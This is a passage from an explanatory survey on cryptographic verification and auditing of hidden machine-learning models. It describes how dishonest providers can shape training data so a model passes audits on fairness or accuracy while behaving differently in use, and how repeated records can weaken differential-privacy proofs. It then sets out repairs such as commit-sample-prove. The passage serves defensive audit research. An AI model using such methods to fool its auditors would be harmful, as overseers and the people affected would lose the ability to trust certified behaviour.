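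Anchuri and colleagues use an even lighter check. The server commits to the value of every unit. The client picks a random output unit, recomputes it from the units that feed into it, picks one of those at random, and continues in this way back to the input. They first tried checking random units anywhere in the network, but most checks passed because the differences between two models usually appeared only in late layers. Following a path back from the output avoids this. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes, and in their experiments the check always caught a server that used a very different model. The security argument covers this kind of substitution, but for servers that forge values in other ways, the only evidence is that the attacks they tried failed. The check also reveals some of the network's internal values.

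### Audits that certified the wrong claim

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for auditing a hidden model and found at least six partly vulnerable to a dishonest provider. The cryptography in these schemes correctly proves that a committed model does well on a particular set of test data, but an auditor wants to know how it will do on new data. Good performance on the test data implies good performance on new data only if the test data are independent of the model.

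That assumption fails if the provider sees the test data before committing to a model. Some of the schemes let auditors use public data, and in others the provider chooses the data. The provider can then design training data so that an honestly trained model behaves well on the test cases and differently almost everywhere else. A proof of honest training does not rule this out, because the provider did follow the training procedure on the data it designed.

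The attack worked with simple decision trees on all six benchmark datasets tested. One model was over 99% accurate on the audit data and under 30% accurate on new data from the same source. Other models had almost no gap between men and women on the audit data and close to the largest possible gap in use. The effect was smaller for a neural network trained on employment data, whose accuracy averaged 89% on the audit data and 70% on new data. Standard statistical tests, which compare the mean and variance of each feature in the training and audit data, did not detect the manipulation.

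A different assumption failed for differential privacy. One scheme proves that the provider added the right amount of random noise during training, but that amount is calculated on the assumption that each person appears only once in the data. If the provider includes someone's record many times, the noise is too small to protect them, even though the proof is valid.

The main repair is a matter of order. Luck and colleagues call it commit-sample-prove:

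1. The provider commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws new test data at random.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes on those data.

Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, draws 10,000 cases and accepts a measured error of up to 7%. A model with a true error above 9% then passes with probability less than 0.001. Several of the vulnerable schemes can use this order with little change, and the scheme with the deposit already uses it.

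The auditor has to draw new data for every audit, because a provider who has already seen the data can prepare a model for it. The auditor should also limit the number of attempts. If each bad model has a 0.001 chance of passing, a provider who submits 1,000 of them could have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

The repair does not work for the privacy scheme, because there the provider must supply the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so that the provider could prove that no record appears twice, but they leave an efficient version to future work.

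The guarantee also assumes that customers' data resemble the auditor's. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* addresses this with OATH, a protocol that certifies fairness on the requests the model receives in use. Such a certificate covers the actual customers but is available only after the model has started making decisions about them.
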